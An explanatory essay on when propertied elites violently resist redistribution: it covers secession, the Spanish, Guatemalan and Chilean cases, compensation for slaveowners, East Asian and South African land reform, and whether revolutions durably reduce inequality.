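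The two percentages differ so much partly because the datasets differ on which countries were democracies. Haggard, Kaufman and Teo (2016), in *Distributive Conflict and Regime Change*, extended the period to 2008 and found 25 breakdowns in one dataset and 27 in the other, with only 9 appearing in both. Many of the governments that fell were barely democratic. In the dataset with the lower percentage, the average Polity score in the year before the breakdown was 4.5.

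Redistribution can be risky even if it causes only a small share of democratic breakdowns. Suppose 100 democracies attempt a large redistribution and 4 of them collapse because of it, while 16 of 900 other democracies collapse for unrelated reasons. Elite reactions cause only a fifth of the breakdowns, but the risk of collapse is 4% for democracies that redistribute, compared with 1.8% for the others. To measure the risk, researchers would also have to count the redistributions that provoked no coup. The risk also depends on the period, because during most of the Cold War a general who overthrew a left-wing government could hope for American support.

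Slater, Smith and Nair (2014), in *Economic Origins of Democratic Breakdown?*, argue that the redistributive theory misunderstands armies. They contend that soldiers in former colonies usually seize power for their own reasons, and succeed because the state is too weak to control them. Using data on 139 countries from 1972 to 2007, they found that coups were less common where taxes were more redistributive, and that authoritarian takeovers did not consistently reduce redistribution from the rich.

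Haggard and Kaufman provide some support for this view. The officers who took over Thailand in 1991 resented the elected assembly's attempts to control military spending, and no left-wing movement was threatening the rich. Thirteen of the 19 breakdowns in the first dataset were in countries that had had a coup in the previous ten years.

The tax evidence may make redistributive taxation look safer than it is, because governments that fear a coup may keep taxes low. It also leaves out the transfers of land, mines and other property that have provoked some of the most violent reactions.

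### Southern secession, 1860–61

Ending slavery is large-scale redistribution, because it takes an asset from owners and gives enslaved people control over their own labour. In 1860 the American South had almost four million enslaved people. Land and slaves together made up 80% of Southerners' wealth (Hall, Huff and Kuriwaki 2019, *Wealth, Slaveownership, and Fighting for the Confederacy*).

The immediate threat to this property was small. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in November 1860. He wanted to keep slavery out of the western territories but said he would leave it alone where it existed. In 1858 he had said that a peaceful end to slavery would take at least a hundred years. A constitutional amendment to abolish slavery would have needed approval from three quarters of the states. If all 15 slave states had opposed it, ratification would have required 45 free states, and there were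 only 18.

Seven slave states left the Union before Lincoln took office. He had won without carrying a single slave state, which showed slaveowners that the North could now elect a president alone. They feared that he would use federal appointments to build an antislavery party among poorer white Southerners, and that slavery would die out in the slave states bordering the North. In March 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently protected slavery in the states that had it, but none of the seven came back. This fits Powell's argument that a slow loss of power keeps the peace only if the declining side trusts that it will stay slow.

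The secessionists did not need the national army to mutiny because state governments commanded their own militias, which seized federal forts and arsenals while most of the army's 16,000 soldiers were on the western frontier. Foreign powers had little influence on the outcome. Confederate leaders expected support from Britain and France, whose textile mills needed cotton, but neither country recognised the Confederacy. The war killed about 700,000 soldiers.

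Many Southerners complained of "a rich man's war, but a poor man's fight", since the wealthy could pay substitutes to serve for them. Hall and colleagues tested this complaint by linking the 1850 census, which covered 3.9 million free people in the future Confederate states, to lists of slaveowners and soldiers. Most soldiers came from households without slaves, because nearly four fifths of free households had none, but households with slaves sent more men on average. Owning any slaves was associated with 0.12 more soldiers per household, and each additional slave with another 0.017.

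Slaveowners might have fought more for some other reason, such as family tradition, so Hall and colleagues also studied a land lottery. In 1832 Georgia took land from the Cherokee and gave it to white citizens by drawing names and plots at random. By 1850 the winners' households owned 0.94 more slaves on average than the losers', and during the war they sent about 0.3 more men to the Confederate army. The effect was at least as large in 1861, before conscription began.

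An effect of 0.3 is suspiciously large. At the rates in the wider data, the winners' extra slaves would account for only about 0.02 more soldiers per household. Comparing families with similar surnames also cuts the estimate in half. Hall and colleagues had to match people by name, and common names could produce false matches on several lists at once. The lottery is therefore good evidence that slave wealth made men more willing to fight, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

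### Spain, 1931–36

Spain became a republic in April 1931. In September 1932 its parliament passed a law that allowed the state to expropriate large estates in 14 central and southern provinces. In Córdoba the law covered about 47% of the cultivated land.

Reform was slow at first and then fast. By the end of 1934 the state had settled only 8,600 families on expropriated estates, although more than 30,000 others had received temporary plots, mainly in the western region of Extremadura. A right-wing government then largely stopped the programme. After a left-wing coalition, the Popular Front, won the election of February 1936, more than 94,000 families received land in March and April alone.

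Researchers disagree about whether a faster start to the reform would have reduced rural conflict. In *Land reform and peasant revolution. Evidence from 1930s Spain*, Domenech and Herreros (2017) recorded monthly strikes and land invasions in the towns of Córdoba and neighbouring Jaén. Peasants who stood to receive land went on strike more often once the reform was under way. In an earlier version of the paper, they found some evidence that strikes fell in towns where officials actually transferred land, and concluded that faster redistribution would have reduced conflict.

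Basco, Domènech and Maravall (2023), in *Land reform and rural conflict. Evidence from 1930s Spain*, reached a less hopeful conclusion about a region where the government did transfer land quickly. The transfers did not reduce conflict, and some kinds increased for several months. Land may have helped peasants to organise, and some new farmers may have earned less than before because the reform was badly designed. This study is the better test of speed, since so little land changed hands in Córdoba and Jaén before the war. Both studies concern rural conflict, so they cannot explain why generals rebelled.

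The generals had begun plotting by early March 1936, before most of the land transfers. An earlier coup attempt had failed in August 1932, a month before the land law passed. Many officers were angry about cuts to the army, self-government for Catalonia and attacks on the Catholic Church. Landowners and financiers shared some of these grievances and had property to protect. Juan March, one of the richest men in Spain, paid for the plane that took General Francisco Franco to Morocco to join the rising. Land reform helps explain why the plotters had wealthy supporters, but it was only one of the officers' reasons for acting.

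The coup of July 1936 failed in Madrid and Barcelona, where many police stayed loyal and union members took up arms. It became a civil war because the rebels controlled the Army of Africa, Spain's most experienced force. Sailors loyal to the Republic were blocking the sea route from Morocco, so German and Italian aircraft flew troops to the mainland. The Soviet Union later armed the Republic. The war lasted until 1939 and killed around half a million people.

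In the areas the Republic held, the rising sped up the redistribution that landowners had feared. In the province of Jaén, reformers had settled just 693 families in the months before the war. After it began, peasants and local committees took over an estimated 65% of the province's land and farmed most of it collectively. The rebels returned estates to their owners as they advanced.

### Guatemala, 1952–54

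Guatemala's land reform began in June 1952 under an elected president, Jacobo Árbenz. About 2% of landowners held about 70% of the farmland. The reform let the government take uncultivated land from large estates and pay for it with 25-year bonds. Within two years, about 100,000 families had received plots.

The largest landowner was the United Fruit Company, an American banana producer. The government offered it about $3 an acre, based on the value the company had declared for tax. The US State Department demanded about $75 an acre on the company's behalf.

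In August 1953 President Eisenhower approved a secret plan to overthrow Árbenz. In June 1954 a few hundred exiles invaded from Honduras with money, weapons and aircraft from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The Guatemalan army could easily have defeated them, but its officers feared that American troops would follow, so they forced Árbenz to resign on 27 June. The exiles' leader, Carlos Castillo Armas, became president and took back almost all the land. A civil war began in 1960, lasted 36 years and killed about 200,000 people.

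Historians still argue about whether the United States was protecting United Fruit or fighting communism when it helped overthrow Guatemala's president, Jacobo Árbenz, in 1954. The company lobbied hard in Washington, and several senior officials had links to it. But Guatemalan communists had helped design the land reform, and American officials feared that the country would become a Soviet ally. Less than a week after Árbenz fell, the US Justice Department sued United Fruit for running a monopoly, which the government would hardly have done if it had been acting mainly for the company.

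Investors seem to have learned of such plans in advance. *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) uses declassified documents to find the dates on which American officials authorised coups, including those against Árbenz and Chile's Salvador Allende, and then looks at the shares of companies that had lost property to the governments concerned. In the four days after an authorisation, the shares of a fully nationalised company rose by 9% more than movements in the wider market would predict. After 16 days the difference was more than 13%. The decisions were top secret, so the most likely explanation is that someone who knew about them traded or told others. The authorisations accounted for more of the rise in share prices than the coups themselves.

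### Chile, 1970–73

Allende, a socialist, won Chile's presidency in September 1970 with 36.6% of the vote. His government nationalised the large copper mines with the unanimous support of Congress. It also bought most of the banks and took control of hundreds of factories, often without asking Congress. Using the land reform law of the previous president, Eduardo Frei, it expropriated about 4,400 estates in less than three years. Frei's government had expropriated about 1,400.

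The armed forces initially defended the constitution. In October 1970 the army's commander, René Schneider, insisted on respecting the election result, and plotters killed him while trying to kidnap him. His successor, Carlos Prats, also refused to support a coup, but other generals turned against him and he resigned in August 1973. Augusto Pinochet took over and joined the coup less than three weeks later, on 11 September. The state had already expropriated most of the large estates by then, so the change of commander explains the timing of the coup better than any new threat to property. Inflation of several hundred per cent a year and long strikes by truck owners had also turned many middle-class Chileans against the government.

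The United States played a smaller part in Chile than in Guatemala. In 1970 President Nixon ordered the CIA to stop Allende from taking office, and the agency supplied weapons to officers plotting to kidnap Schneider. It later gave millions of dollars to opposition parties and newspapers. A US Senate investigation in 1975 found no evidence that Americans took a direct part in the 1973 coup.

Pinochet's dictatorship killed more than 3,000 people. It gave back about 30% of the expropriated land and returned most of the seized companies to private owners, but kept the big copper mines under state ownership.

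Girardi and Bowles (2018), in *Institution shocks and economic outcomes*, found that share prices on the Santiago stock exchange fell by about a fifth on the first trading day after Allende's election and rose by more than half when trading resumed after the coup. They knew of no earlier study that had found such large effects from a political event. They conclude that investors saw Allende as a threat to private ownership itself and expected the generals to restore it.

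### What a jump in share prices shows

The size of a jump in share price depends on how surprised investors are as well as how much they gain. Suppose a share will be worth 100 if a coup takes place and 40 if it doesn't, so the coup is worth 60 to the owner whatever investors expect. If investors think the chance of a coup is 10%, the share trades at 46, and a coup more than doubles its price. If they think the chance is 80%, it already trades at 88, and the coup adds only 14%.

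The jump in Santiago therefore shows that shareholders expected to gain and that the coup, or its success, surprised many of them. It does not show that they organised it, because people often profit from events they did not cause. If most large shareholders had known about the plot, they would probably have bought shares beforehand, making the jump smaller.

The rises in share prices after coups were secretly authorised are more incriminating, because they suggest that planners or their contacts were leaking information to investors. But an official who buys shares after approving a coup may have approved it for other reasons. To show that a company caused a coup, historians need evidence of what it asked for and whether the request changed the decision.

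### What the violent cases have in common

Much of the property under threat in these countries consisted of slaves, farmland and mines, which owners could not easily move abroad. Owners also doubted that reformers would stop at the limits they had announced. The cases differed more in how soon owners faced losses. Southern slaveowners fought over a danger that might have been decades away, whereas landowners in Guatemala and Chile lost their estates within a few years.

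Lawful resistance also no longer looked promising. Spain's right won the November 1933 election and used its victory to obstruct land reform. Most of its leaders stayed within parliamentary politics until they lost the 1936 election. In Guatemala, the Supreme Court tried to halt expropriations in 1953, and Congress dismissed the judges responsible. Chile's opposition won about 55% of the vote in March 1973 but fell short of the two-thirds Senate majority it needed to remove Allende, whose term ran until 1976.

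Each elite also had an armed force willing to act against the government, or at least unwilling to defend it. Civil war followed directly only in the United States and Spain, where each side kept enough soldiers to fight on. Foreign help was probably decisive in Guatemala and very important in Spain, but the Confederacy fought for four years without a foreign ally.

These cases all ended in violence, so they can't be used to estimate how often the same conditions end peacefully. Most of those conditions were present in Chile under Frei in the late 1960s. His government was expropriating land, which its owners could not move, and a strong left was demanding more. In 1969 a general led a mutiny over pay, but there was no coup while Frei was president. One difference is that landowners still had a good chance of winning the next election, which their candidate lost to Allende by just over one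 percentage point. Jamaica's planters also did not go to war, despite having their own militia, when Britain abolished slavery in the 1830s and compensated them.

Peru carried out a much larger land reform than Frei's without a landowners' revolt. In June 1969 General Juan Velasco, who had seized power the year before, sent troops to occupy the large sugar estates on the coast. Over the next decade the state took close to half the country's private farmland. Maoist rebels, not landowners trying to recover their estates, started the civil war in 1980.

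Peru's landowners could not move their land or vote General Velasco out, and inflation destroyed most of the value of the bonds they received as compensation. Other generals removed him in 1975 and slowed the reform, but they did not give the estates back. The landowners never rebelled, probably because the officers whose support they would have needed were running the reform.

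## What has persuaded elites to accept losing property?

Jamaica's planters gave up slavery in the 1830s without a war, while slaveowners in the American South fought one over a danger that might have been decades away. The earlier example of an elite deciding whether to fight suggests a reason. That elite owned property worth 100 and had an 80% chance of winning a fight that would cost it 15, so it expected to keep 65 by fighting and should have accepted any secure payment above that. With only a 30% chance of winning, it should have accepted any secure payment above 15.

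A government can avoid a fight with owners by paying them more or by weakening their ability to resist. But the more it pays, the less it redistributes. Owners who receive 65 for property worth 100 lose only 35, and if the new owners have to pay the 65 themselves, they gain only 35.

### Britain's payment to slaveowners

Parliament voted to abolish slavery in August 1833, which freed more than 760,000 people the following year, at least in name. It paid their owners £20 million and gave the formerly enslaved people nothing. Bennett and Anson (2025), in *The Compensation Agency Business*, put the payment at about 5% of gross national product and 40% of the Treasury's annual tax income.

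Former slave owners were also compensated with the labour of the people they had enslaved. Under the *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833*, every enslaved person aged six or over became an "apprenticed" labourer. Apprentices worked unpaid for their former owners for three quarters of the working week, according to King's Collections, a King's College London website. The system was due to last up to six years but ended after four, in August 1838, by which time an apprentice had done the equivalent of three years' full-time unpaid work.

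Owners received about £26 in cash per enslaved person. Edward Stanley, the colonial secretary, told the House of Commons that the average value was £37.50, so on his figures the owners received about 70% in money and some of the rest in labour. Hansard's record of the debate on 30 July 1833 shows how money was traded against labour. The government had first proposed a loan of £15 million, and one member complained that the extra £5 million was meant to buy the planters' agreement, which they still had not given. Stanley replied that the Commons had since cut five years from the planned apprenticeship and could not fairly cut the money as well.

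The planters were in a weak position to refuse. About four fifths of the people in Britain's American colonies were enslaved, according to figures in Beauvois's *Compensation as a Driving Force for Abolition*, so the planters relied on British troops for protection. Around 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled in the winter of 1831–32. The Reform Act of 1832 then abolished many of the parliamentary seats held by the planters' allies, and more than 200 candidates who had pledged to support immediate abolition won election that year, according to Baker's *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (2024). Stanley warned that if Jamaica resisted, its slave owners would forfeit their share of the £20 million.

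Owners also did not have to trust later governments to keep paying them. Bankers led by Nathan Rothschild and Moses Montefiore lent the Treasury £15 million for cash payments, and owners received the remaining £5 million in government stock. Bennett and Anson found that the recipients had sold almost all of this stock by 1844. Taxpayers finished paying off the debt only in 2015, according to a Treasury statement reported by the Tax Justice Network (2020).

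### The case against paying owners

Compensation treated the slaveowners as the injured party. Daniel O'Connell, the Irish leader, told the Commons that English law had never sanctioned slavery, so the owners had lost nothing they had a right to. Another member asked why the people of England should pay when they had not enslaved anyone. Paying any sum for the loss of a slave also implies that one person can rightfully own another.

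Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the abolitionists in Parliament, supported paying slave owners the £20 million, although he thought it far more than the slaves were worth. He predicted that the government could buy emancipation for a quarter of the price if it waited a year. But he expected a rebellion in the meantime, and said that Britain would then spend more than £20 million on soldiers to fight people who were "merely asserting their natural rights".

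Buxton's argument is a good reason to pay the owners if the alternative was more years of slavery and a war, but it is not a reason to pay only them. Parliament could also have given the freed people land or money, but they had no representatives in the Commons and no power to hold up the bill.

Most other governments that abolished slavery in the Americas made similar choices. France, Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands paid owners, and several governments required years of further labour from adults or from children born after a certain date. In Puerto Rico, owners received money for the first three slaves they freed and land for any others. Most colonial owners were too weak to fight a European state, so these cases don't show that payment was essential to peace. Brazil freed its last slaves in 1888 without paying their owners and had no civil war. However, angry planters withdrew their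 support from the monarchy, and army officers overthrew it the next year.

### Could the United States have bought out its slaveowners?

In *The Economics of Emancipation* (1973), the economic historian Claudia Goldin calculated what a similar purchase would have cost the United States. She valued the country's slaves at $2.7 billion in 1860. If the government had paid with thirty-year bonds at 6% interest, it would have needed about $195 million a year in taxes. That was $7.25 for each white American, or about 5% of an average income of $141.

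The American Civil War cost far more than compensating slaveholders would have. Goldin and Lewis (1975), in *The Economic Cost of the American Civil War*, estimated its cost at $6.7 billion in 1860 dollars, counting military spending, destroyed property and the lost earnings of the dead and wounded. The North's share alone was $3.4 billion, so Northerners would have saved money even if they had paid for the freedom of every slave themselves.

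Goldin and Lewis also estimated the war's cost from how much less Americans consumed up to 1909 than they would have if the prewar trend had continued, and got $14.7 billion. But that includes up to $2 billion for freed people who chose to work fewer hours, which was a gain for them. The lower figure is the fairer comparison, though even that understates the advantage of a purchase, because a purchase would have moved $2.7 billion from taxpayers to slaveowners, whereas most of the war's cost was wealth destroyed.

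Estimates based on output also leave out the harm slavery did to enslaved people. In *One Giant Leap*, Hornbeck and Logan (2025) include that harm and find that emancipation was worth as much to the economy as a 4% to 35% rise in productivity. The range is wide because nobody can put a precise value on lost freedom.

Although a purchase would have been much cheaper, nobody arranged one, partly because of its size. The British payment was about 5% of a year's national income, while $2.7 billion was around 60% of America's. Northern voters would also have been paying people they increasingly regarded as political enemies. *The Origin of the American Civil War* (1974) puts the burden at 9% of income if only Northerners had paid.

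Neither side knew in 1860 what the war would cost, and many on both sides expected it to be short. But Goldin points out that if Southerners had known how much the North would lose by fighting, they could have held out for much more than the market value of their slaves.

An essay on the economics website Econlib objects that the calculation is speculative because nobody offered the Confederates a price, and that they wanted power over Black people as well as money. President Lincoln did make an offer to the slave states that had stayed in the Union. In 1862 he asked them to free their slaves gradually in return for federal money, and most of their congressmen refused. The bill that followed would have paid $300 per slave, which Goldin says was slightly less than half the 1860 price, so the refusal does not prove that owners would have rejected a better offer. Congress paid about the same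 rate in Washington, D.C., where it had the authority to abolish slavery without owners' consent.

The seceding states had already ignored a proposed constitutional guarantee that they could keep slavery, so they probably would not have accepted cash to end it, at least while they thought they could win a war.

### Land reform in East Asia

Landlords in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan lost much of their land after the Second World War and received far less than it was worth. All three governments capped landholdings, bought the excess and sold it to the tenants who were farming it.

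| | Japan, 1946–50 | South Korea, from 1948 | Taiwan, 1949–53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What landlords could keep | About 1 hectare of rented land in most regions, or none if they lived elsewhere | Up to about 3 hectares that they farmed themselves | About 3 hectares of average rice land |
| Price | Fixed sum based on 1945 values | 1.5 times a normal year's harvest | 2.5 times a year's main crop |
| Form of payment | Mostly long-term bonds | Five-year bonds, paid in cash at the official rice price | 70% in ten-year bonds payable in crops, 30% in shares of state companies |
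| Share of farmland moved | Over a third | About half, much of it sold privately before the state could buy it | About a quarter, including public land |

Before the reforms, many tenants paid around half of their crop in rent, so Taiwan's price of 2.5 crops equalled about five years' rent. With the annual discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, rent that continues forever is worth ten years' rent. Taiwanese landlords therefore received roughly half the value of their land, while South Korean landlords received about 30%.

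Inflation reduced the value of some of these payments much further. Japanese wholesale prices rose about sixtyfold between 1945 and 1949, so a sum fixed in 1945 lost more than 98% of its value. South Korean landlords received their payments during and after the Korean War, when the official price of rice was well below the market price. Taiwan's bonds held their value better because the government paid them in rice and sweet potatoes.

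Landlords in Japan and South Korea had little choice. Japan was under American occupation and had no army. In December 1945 its government passed a reform that would have let landlords keep about five hectares of rented land, but the occupation authorities insisted on a stricter one. In South Korea, the American military government began by selling farmland that had belonged to Japanese owners. North Korea had already given landlords' fields to tenants free, so many Southern landlords sold early at whatever price they could get.

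Taiwan's rulers were Chinese Nationalists who had come from the mainland and owned little land on the island. Their troops had killed thousands of Taiwanese in 1947, including many local leaders, so landlords knew that resistance might be dangerous. The company shares gave landlords a stake in industry, and a few families became leading industrialists. Many small landlords distrusted the shares and quickly sold them for much less than face value.

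The substitute assets probably made the reform easier to accept in Taiwan, but Japan's experience suggests they were not essential. Japanese landlords ended up with almost nothing and still did not rebel. They organised instead, and in 1965, long after the land had gone to their former tenants, they persuaded parliament to grant them further payments.

### When the rulers are not the landlords

The political scientist Michael Albertus thinks these reforms fit a general pattern. In *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), he assembled historical data on land reform and found that dictatorships redistributed land more often than democracies did. This contradicts the usual expectation that poor voters will take more from landlords than a dictator would. His dissertation, *Political regimes and redistribution*, found the same pattern in Latin America, where it also covered seizures of banks and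 natural resources.

Albertus argues that a ruler redistributes land when landlords are outside the group that keeps him in power and might threaten him, and when no legislature or court can stop him. He does not argue that dictators care more about the poor. He traces splits between rulers and landlords to foreign occupation, ethnic differences, the growth of other industries and officials' efforts to free the state from landlords' influence. General Velasco's reform in Peru fits this account well. Where landlords and rulers belong to the same families, dictators protect large estates.

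Democracies usually tax the income from property instead of redistributing the property itself. *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (2022) argues that this is because opponents can block a transfer of wealth more easily than yearly taxes and benefits. It adds that some autocrats redistribute land mainly to prevent democracy, since peasants who already have farms have less to gain from the vote.

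The timing of democracy could account for some of the pattern. Many countries had dictators when most of their people were farmers and a few families owned the land. By the time they became democracies, many people had moved to cities and earlier governments had already broken up estates. A few elected governments have redistributed a great deal of land by paying owners well for it. In 1903 the British Parliament offered to lend Irish tenants the full price of their farms and to pay landlords a 12% bonus for selling, and landlords sold millions of acres.

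Albertus's *Land Power* (2025) covers two centuries of land transfers around the world, with attention to who received the land. Some governments gave it to tenants, but others put it into collective farms or took it from indigenous people for settlers. A ruler strong enough to overrule landlords can also overrule peasants. Mexico gave villages about half of the country's land over the twentieth century but barred most recipients from selling or mortgaging their plots until 1992, which kept them dependent on the ruling party.

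### South Africa's guarantees

South Africa's white minority still controlled the army, the civil service and most of the economy when it began negotiating with the African National Congress (ANC) in 1990. Neither side could defeat the other, so the ANC needed to persuade people with weapons and property that they would be safe under a government elected mainly by Black voters.

In 1992 Joe Slovo, national chairman of the South African Communist Party and an ally of the ANC, proposed "sunset clauses", concessions that would expire after a fixed period. The interim constitution of 1993 provided for a coalition government for up to five years. Any party with at least a fifth of the seats could appoint a deputy president, which allowed F. W. de Klerk, the last white president, to stay in government after the 1994 election. Civil servants also kept their jobs and pensions for the time being.

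A temporary guarantee can be valuable to an elite and still leave the majority free to act once it expires. If an elite values each year of protection at 90% of the year before, five years are worth 41% as much as permanent protection. South Africa's temporary promises mainly protected politicians and officials, who had the power to disrupt the transition.

Property owners received a more lasting guarantee in section 25 of South Africa's 1996 constitution, which allows the state to expropriate land for reform but requires "just and equitable" compensation. Courts must consider market value along with other factors, such as how the owner acquired the land and how much the state invested in it. Changing the clause requires a two-thirds majority in the National Assembly.

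The ANC aimed to transfer 30% of white-owned farmland within five years of taking power. By the late 2010s, state programmes had transferred only about a tenth. A commentary in the Daily Maverick, a South African newspaper, blames the property clause for leaving wealth in the hands of the apartheid-era elite.

The clause is only part of the explanation. For years the government bought land only from willing sellers at market prices, which the constitution did not require, and it spent less than 1% of its budget on land reform. Corruption also diverted some farms to politically connected people. In 2021 an amendment to allow expropriation without compensation failed, with 204 votes in favour and 145 against, because it needed 267. A law signed in January 2025 permits expropriation without compensation in limited circumstances, under the existing clause.

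### The price of a guarantee

Outgoing elites have often written such protections into constitutions themselves. In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), Albertus and Victor Menaldo trace these constitutions back to 1800 and describe their provisions, including biased electoral systems, appointed legislators, legal immunity and a requirement for large majorities to pass any amendment.

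After General Pinochet lost a referendum on his rule in Chile, the opposition won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats in 1989. But his constitution added nine appointed senators, which gave the right a majority of 25 to 22. Chile did not abolish the appointed seats until 2005.

Albertus and Menaldo (2013) studied redistribution in countries around the world between 1972 and 2008. Democracies redistributed more than dictatorships only where elites were weak during the transition, for example because of a threat of revolution. Democracies also redistributed more if they wrote a new constitution instead of keeping one from the old elite. This may help explain why other researchers have found so little effect of democracy on inequality, because their averages combine democracies that were free to redistribute with others that were not.

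The effect of a constitution on redistribution is hard to isolate because strong elites are more likely to get the constitution they want, and might have blocked redistribution without it. Albertus and Menaldo used statistical methods meant to separate the constitution's effect from that of elite strength, and obtained similar results on three measures of redistribution, but the size of the constitution's effect remains uncertain.

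Such guarantees seem to protect elites even after they give up power, though scholars have also doubted that they can. *Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo 2014) found that former dictators who left their own constitution in place were less likely to suffer severe punishment, such as prison or exile. This protection for elites is why the guarantees disadvantage everyone else.

Who negotiates the guarantees matters too. Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer argue in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy* that a constitution tends to strengthen liberal democracy when elites with different supporters agree on it, because each wants protection from whoever wins the next election. South Africa's constitution was closer to such an agreement than Chile's, which a dictatorship wrote alone.

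The promises that persuade owners not to fight also let them keep more of their wealth. Like the threat of capital flight, a constitutional limit on taxes makes democracy safer for the rich but reduces what the poor gain from it. A guarantee generous enough to satisfy the elite can therefore turn the poor against the settlement. Albertus and Menaldo see signs of this in South Africa, where, they write, many people now want large-scale redistribution even if it means losing their democracy.

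## Do revolutions reduce inequality, and does the change last?

Some South Africans would apparently give up democracy for large-scale redistribution, so they must expect a break with the old order to reduce inequality permanently. The historian Walter Scheidel makes the best-known case that little else reduces it much. In *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality*, an extract from his book *The Great Leveler*, Scheidel (2017) names four forces that have significantly reduced inequality over thousands of years: mass war, transformative revolution, state collapse and catastrophic plague.

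A plague makes workers scarce, which raises wages and lowers rents. When a state collapses, the people who lived off its taxes and offices lose their incomes. Mass war brings heavy taxes and inflation, and it destroys capital. Revolutionaries take property directly from its owners. Scheidel ends his book by warning that, with very rare exceptions, equality "was only ever brought forth in sorrow", as Eaton (2017) reports in *Is catastrophe the only cure for inequality?*.

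### Russia, China and Cuba

Russia's revolution of 1917 was followed by one of the largest falls in inequality on record. In *From Soviets to Oligarchs* (2018), the economists Filip Novokmet, Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman estimated that the top tenth of Russians received 45% to 50% of all income in 1905 but 20% to 25% for most of the Soviet period. The Soviet figures understate inequality because they leave out officials' access to better flats and special shops. By the mid-1990s, after communism had ended, the top tenth's share was back above 45%.

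China lost much of its equality even though the revolutionary government stayed in power. Piketty, Zucman and Li Yang estimate that the top tenth's share of income rose from 27% in 1978, when market reforms began, to 41% in 2015. In Cuba, too, inequality fell after the revolution and then rose again. *equal by catastrophe*, a critical review of Scheidel's book, quotes his figures for the Gini coefficient of market income, which was at least 0.55 in 1959, the year of the revolution, fell to 0.22 in 1986 and rose to about 0.42 in 2004.

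Tens of millions of people died in the Russian and Chinese revolutions and under the regimes that followed. Russia's civil war killed perhaps eight million people, mostly through hunger and disease. At least five million more starved in 1932–33, after Stalin forced peasants into collective farms, and his police shot nearly 700,000 people in 1937–38. China's land reform killed between several hundred thousand and two million people, and the famine of 1959–61 killed between 15 and 45 million.

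In both countries, most of these people died after the landlords had lost their land. Equality did not require their deaths, many of which resulted from later policies. But a government powerful enough to seize every estate could also impose those policies, and nobody could vote it out.

One objection in the same review is that revolutions equalise only by making most people poorer. That was true in the famine years, but life expectancy in China rose from around 40 in 1949 to around 65 by the late 1970s. A better objection to revolution is that Taiwan and South Korea broke up large estates without collectivising farms, and became far richer.

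### Peaceful declines

Sweden is a difficult case for Scheidel because it stayed out of both world wars and had no revolution. The top 1% of Swedes received about 20% of all income before tax at the start of the twentieth century and about 5% in 1980. Scheidel replies that the wars still led Sweden to mobilise and raise taxes. The wars may well have started the decline, but it continued for 35 years after 1945, so peacetime politics and growth probably caused much of it.

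The economist Daniel Waldenström also argues in *Richer and More Equal* (2024) that historians have given the wars too much credit for the fall in wealth inequality across the West. He attributes the fall mainly to ordinary people acquiring homes and pension savings, which reduced the share of wealth held by the rich without destroying their fortunes.

Latin America after 2000 provides weaker evidence. The average Gini coefficient there fell by about 6%, from about 0.53 in the late 1990s to 0.50 in 2010, compared with a fall of 60% in Cuba between 1959 and 1986. The Latin American decline came as pay gaps between more and less educated workers narrowed and governments gave more cash to poor families. Household surveys also miss many of the richest people, and tax records from Brazil suggest that the richest people's share of income hardly fell.

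But small declines can add up. If a Gini coefficient of 0.50 fell by 1% of its current value every year, it would reach 0.30 after fifty years without any dramatic event. Taxes and transfers can also greatly reduce inequality in any given year. In 2019 they cut Finland's Gini by almost half, to a level not far above Cuba's lowest figure.

### The problem with starting from the outcome

Scheidel looks for large falls in inequality and asks what came before them. That method cannot show how often violence reduces inequality. Suppose ten countries had a very large fall, nine of them just after a war or revolution. Those nine would be most of the cases if only twelve countries had such an upheaval, but very few of them if 300 did. Scheidel acknowledges that many wars and most peasant revolts left inequality unchanged, but readers who remember only the four forces may overestimate how often such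 upheavals reduce it.

For most of the past few thousand years, large-scale peaceful redistribution was hardly possible. Few governments could measure incomes, let alone tax them progressively, and the poor could not vote. We can therefore infer little about what a modern democracy can do from the absence of peaceful levelling in ancient Rome. Scheidel is still pessimistic, and told Stanford News, in *Stanford historian uncovers a grim correlation between violence and inequality*, that reversing the current trend towards concentrated incomes might be "nearly impossible".

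### What happened to the old elites' families

A revolution can also leave the old elite's descendants ahead. During China's land reform, officials gave rural families class labels such as "landlord" and "poor peasant", and for decades a bad label could keep children out of universities and good jobs. *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) combines archival records from the period with modern censuses and household surveys to compare the descendants of elite and other families.

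The revolution leveled incomes and schooling for a time. But the grandchildren of the old elite now earn 16% more than other people and have had over 11% more schooling, or about one extra year for someone who would otherwise have had nine. Alesina and colleagues found evidence that families had passed on knowledge, skills and values, and that their kinship networks had survived.

This lead is much smaller than the one their grandparents had. By official figures, landlords were less than 5% of the rural population before the reform but owned 38% of the land, about twelve times as much per person as everyone else. Land and income are different measures, but the revolution evidently reduced these families' advantage greatly without ending it. A 16% gap between two groups of families could not produce China's renewed inequality, so most of that inequality comes from new fortunes.

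In the American South, the recovery was faster. Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, compared white households that were equally wealthy in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. Emancipation wiped out the wealth held in slaves, and by 1870 the households that had owned more slaves had lost substantially more than the others. Their sons had almost caught up with the other households' sons by 1900, and their grandsons had caught up completely by 1940.

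Ager and colleagues think marriage and connections to other elite families helped, and found less evidence that inherited skills or entrepreneurship mattered. Skills may have mattered more in China because the state had taken the elite's land and broken up its social ties. Southern planters mostly kept their land, and their allies regained control of the state governments within about a decade of the war.

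Emancipation reduced inequality overall, though the Southern study cannot show this because it compares slaveowners' descendants with those of other wealthy white families. *Wealth of Two Nations*, by Ellora Derenoncourt and colleagues, estimates that white Americans had about 60 times as much wealth per person as Black Americans in 1860 and about 10 times as much in 1920. Former slaveowners' families could regain their place among white Southerners even though they no longer owned other people.

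### How often the old regime returns

Old elites sometimes regain control of the state. *Revolutionary Violence and Counterrevolution* (Clarke, 2023) examines 123 revolutions between 1900 and 2015 in which large numbers of ordinary people helped to overthrow a government. Of these, 53% faced at least one coup, invasion or uprising within ten years that aimed to restore some version of the old regime, and 18% were overturned.

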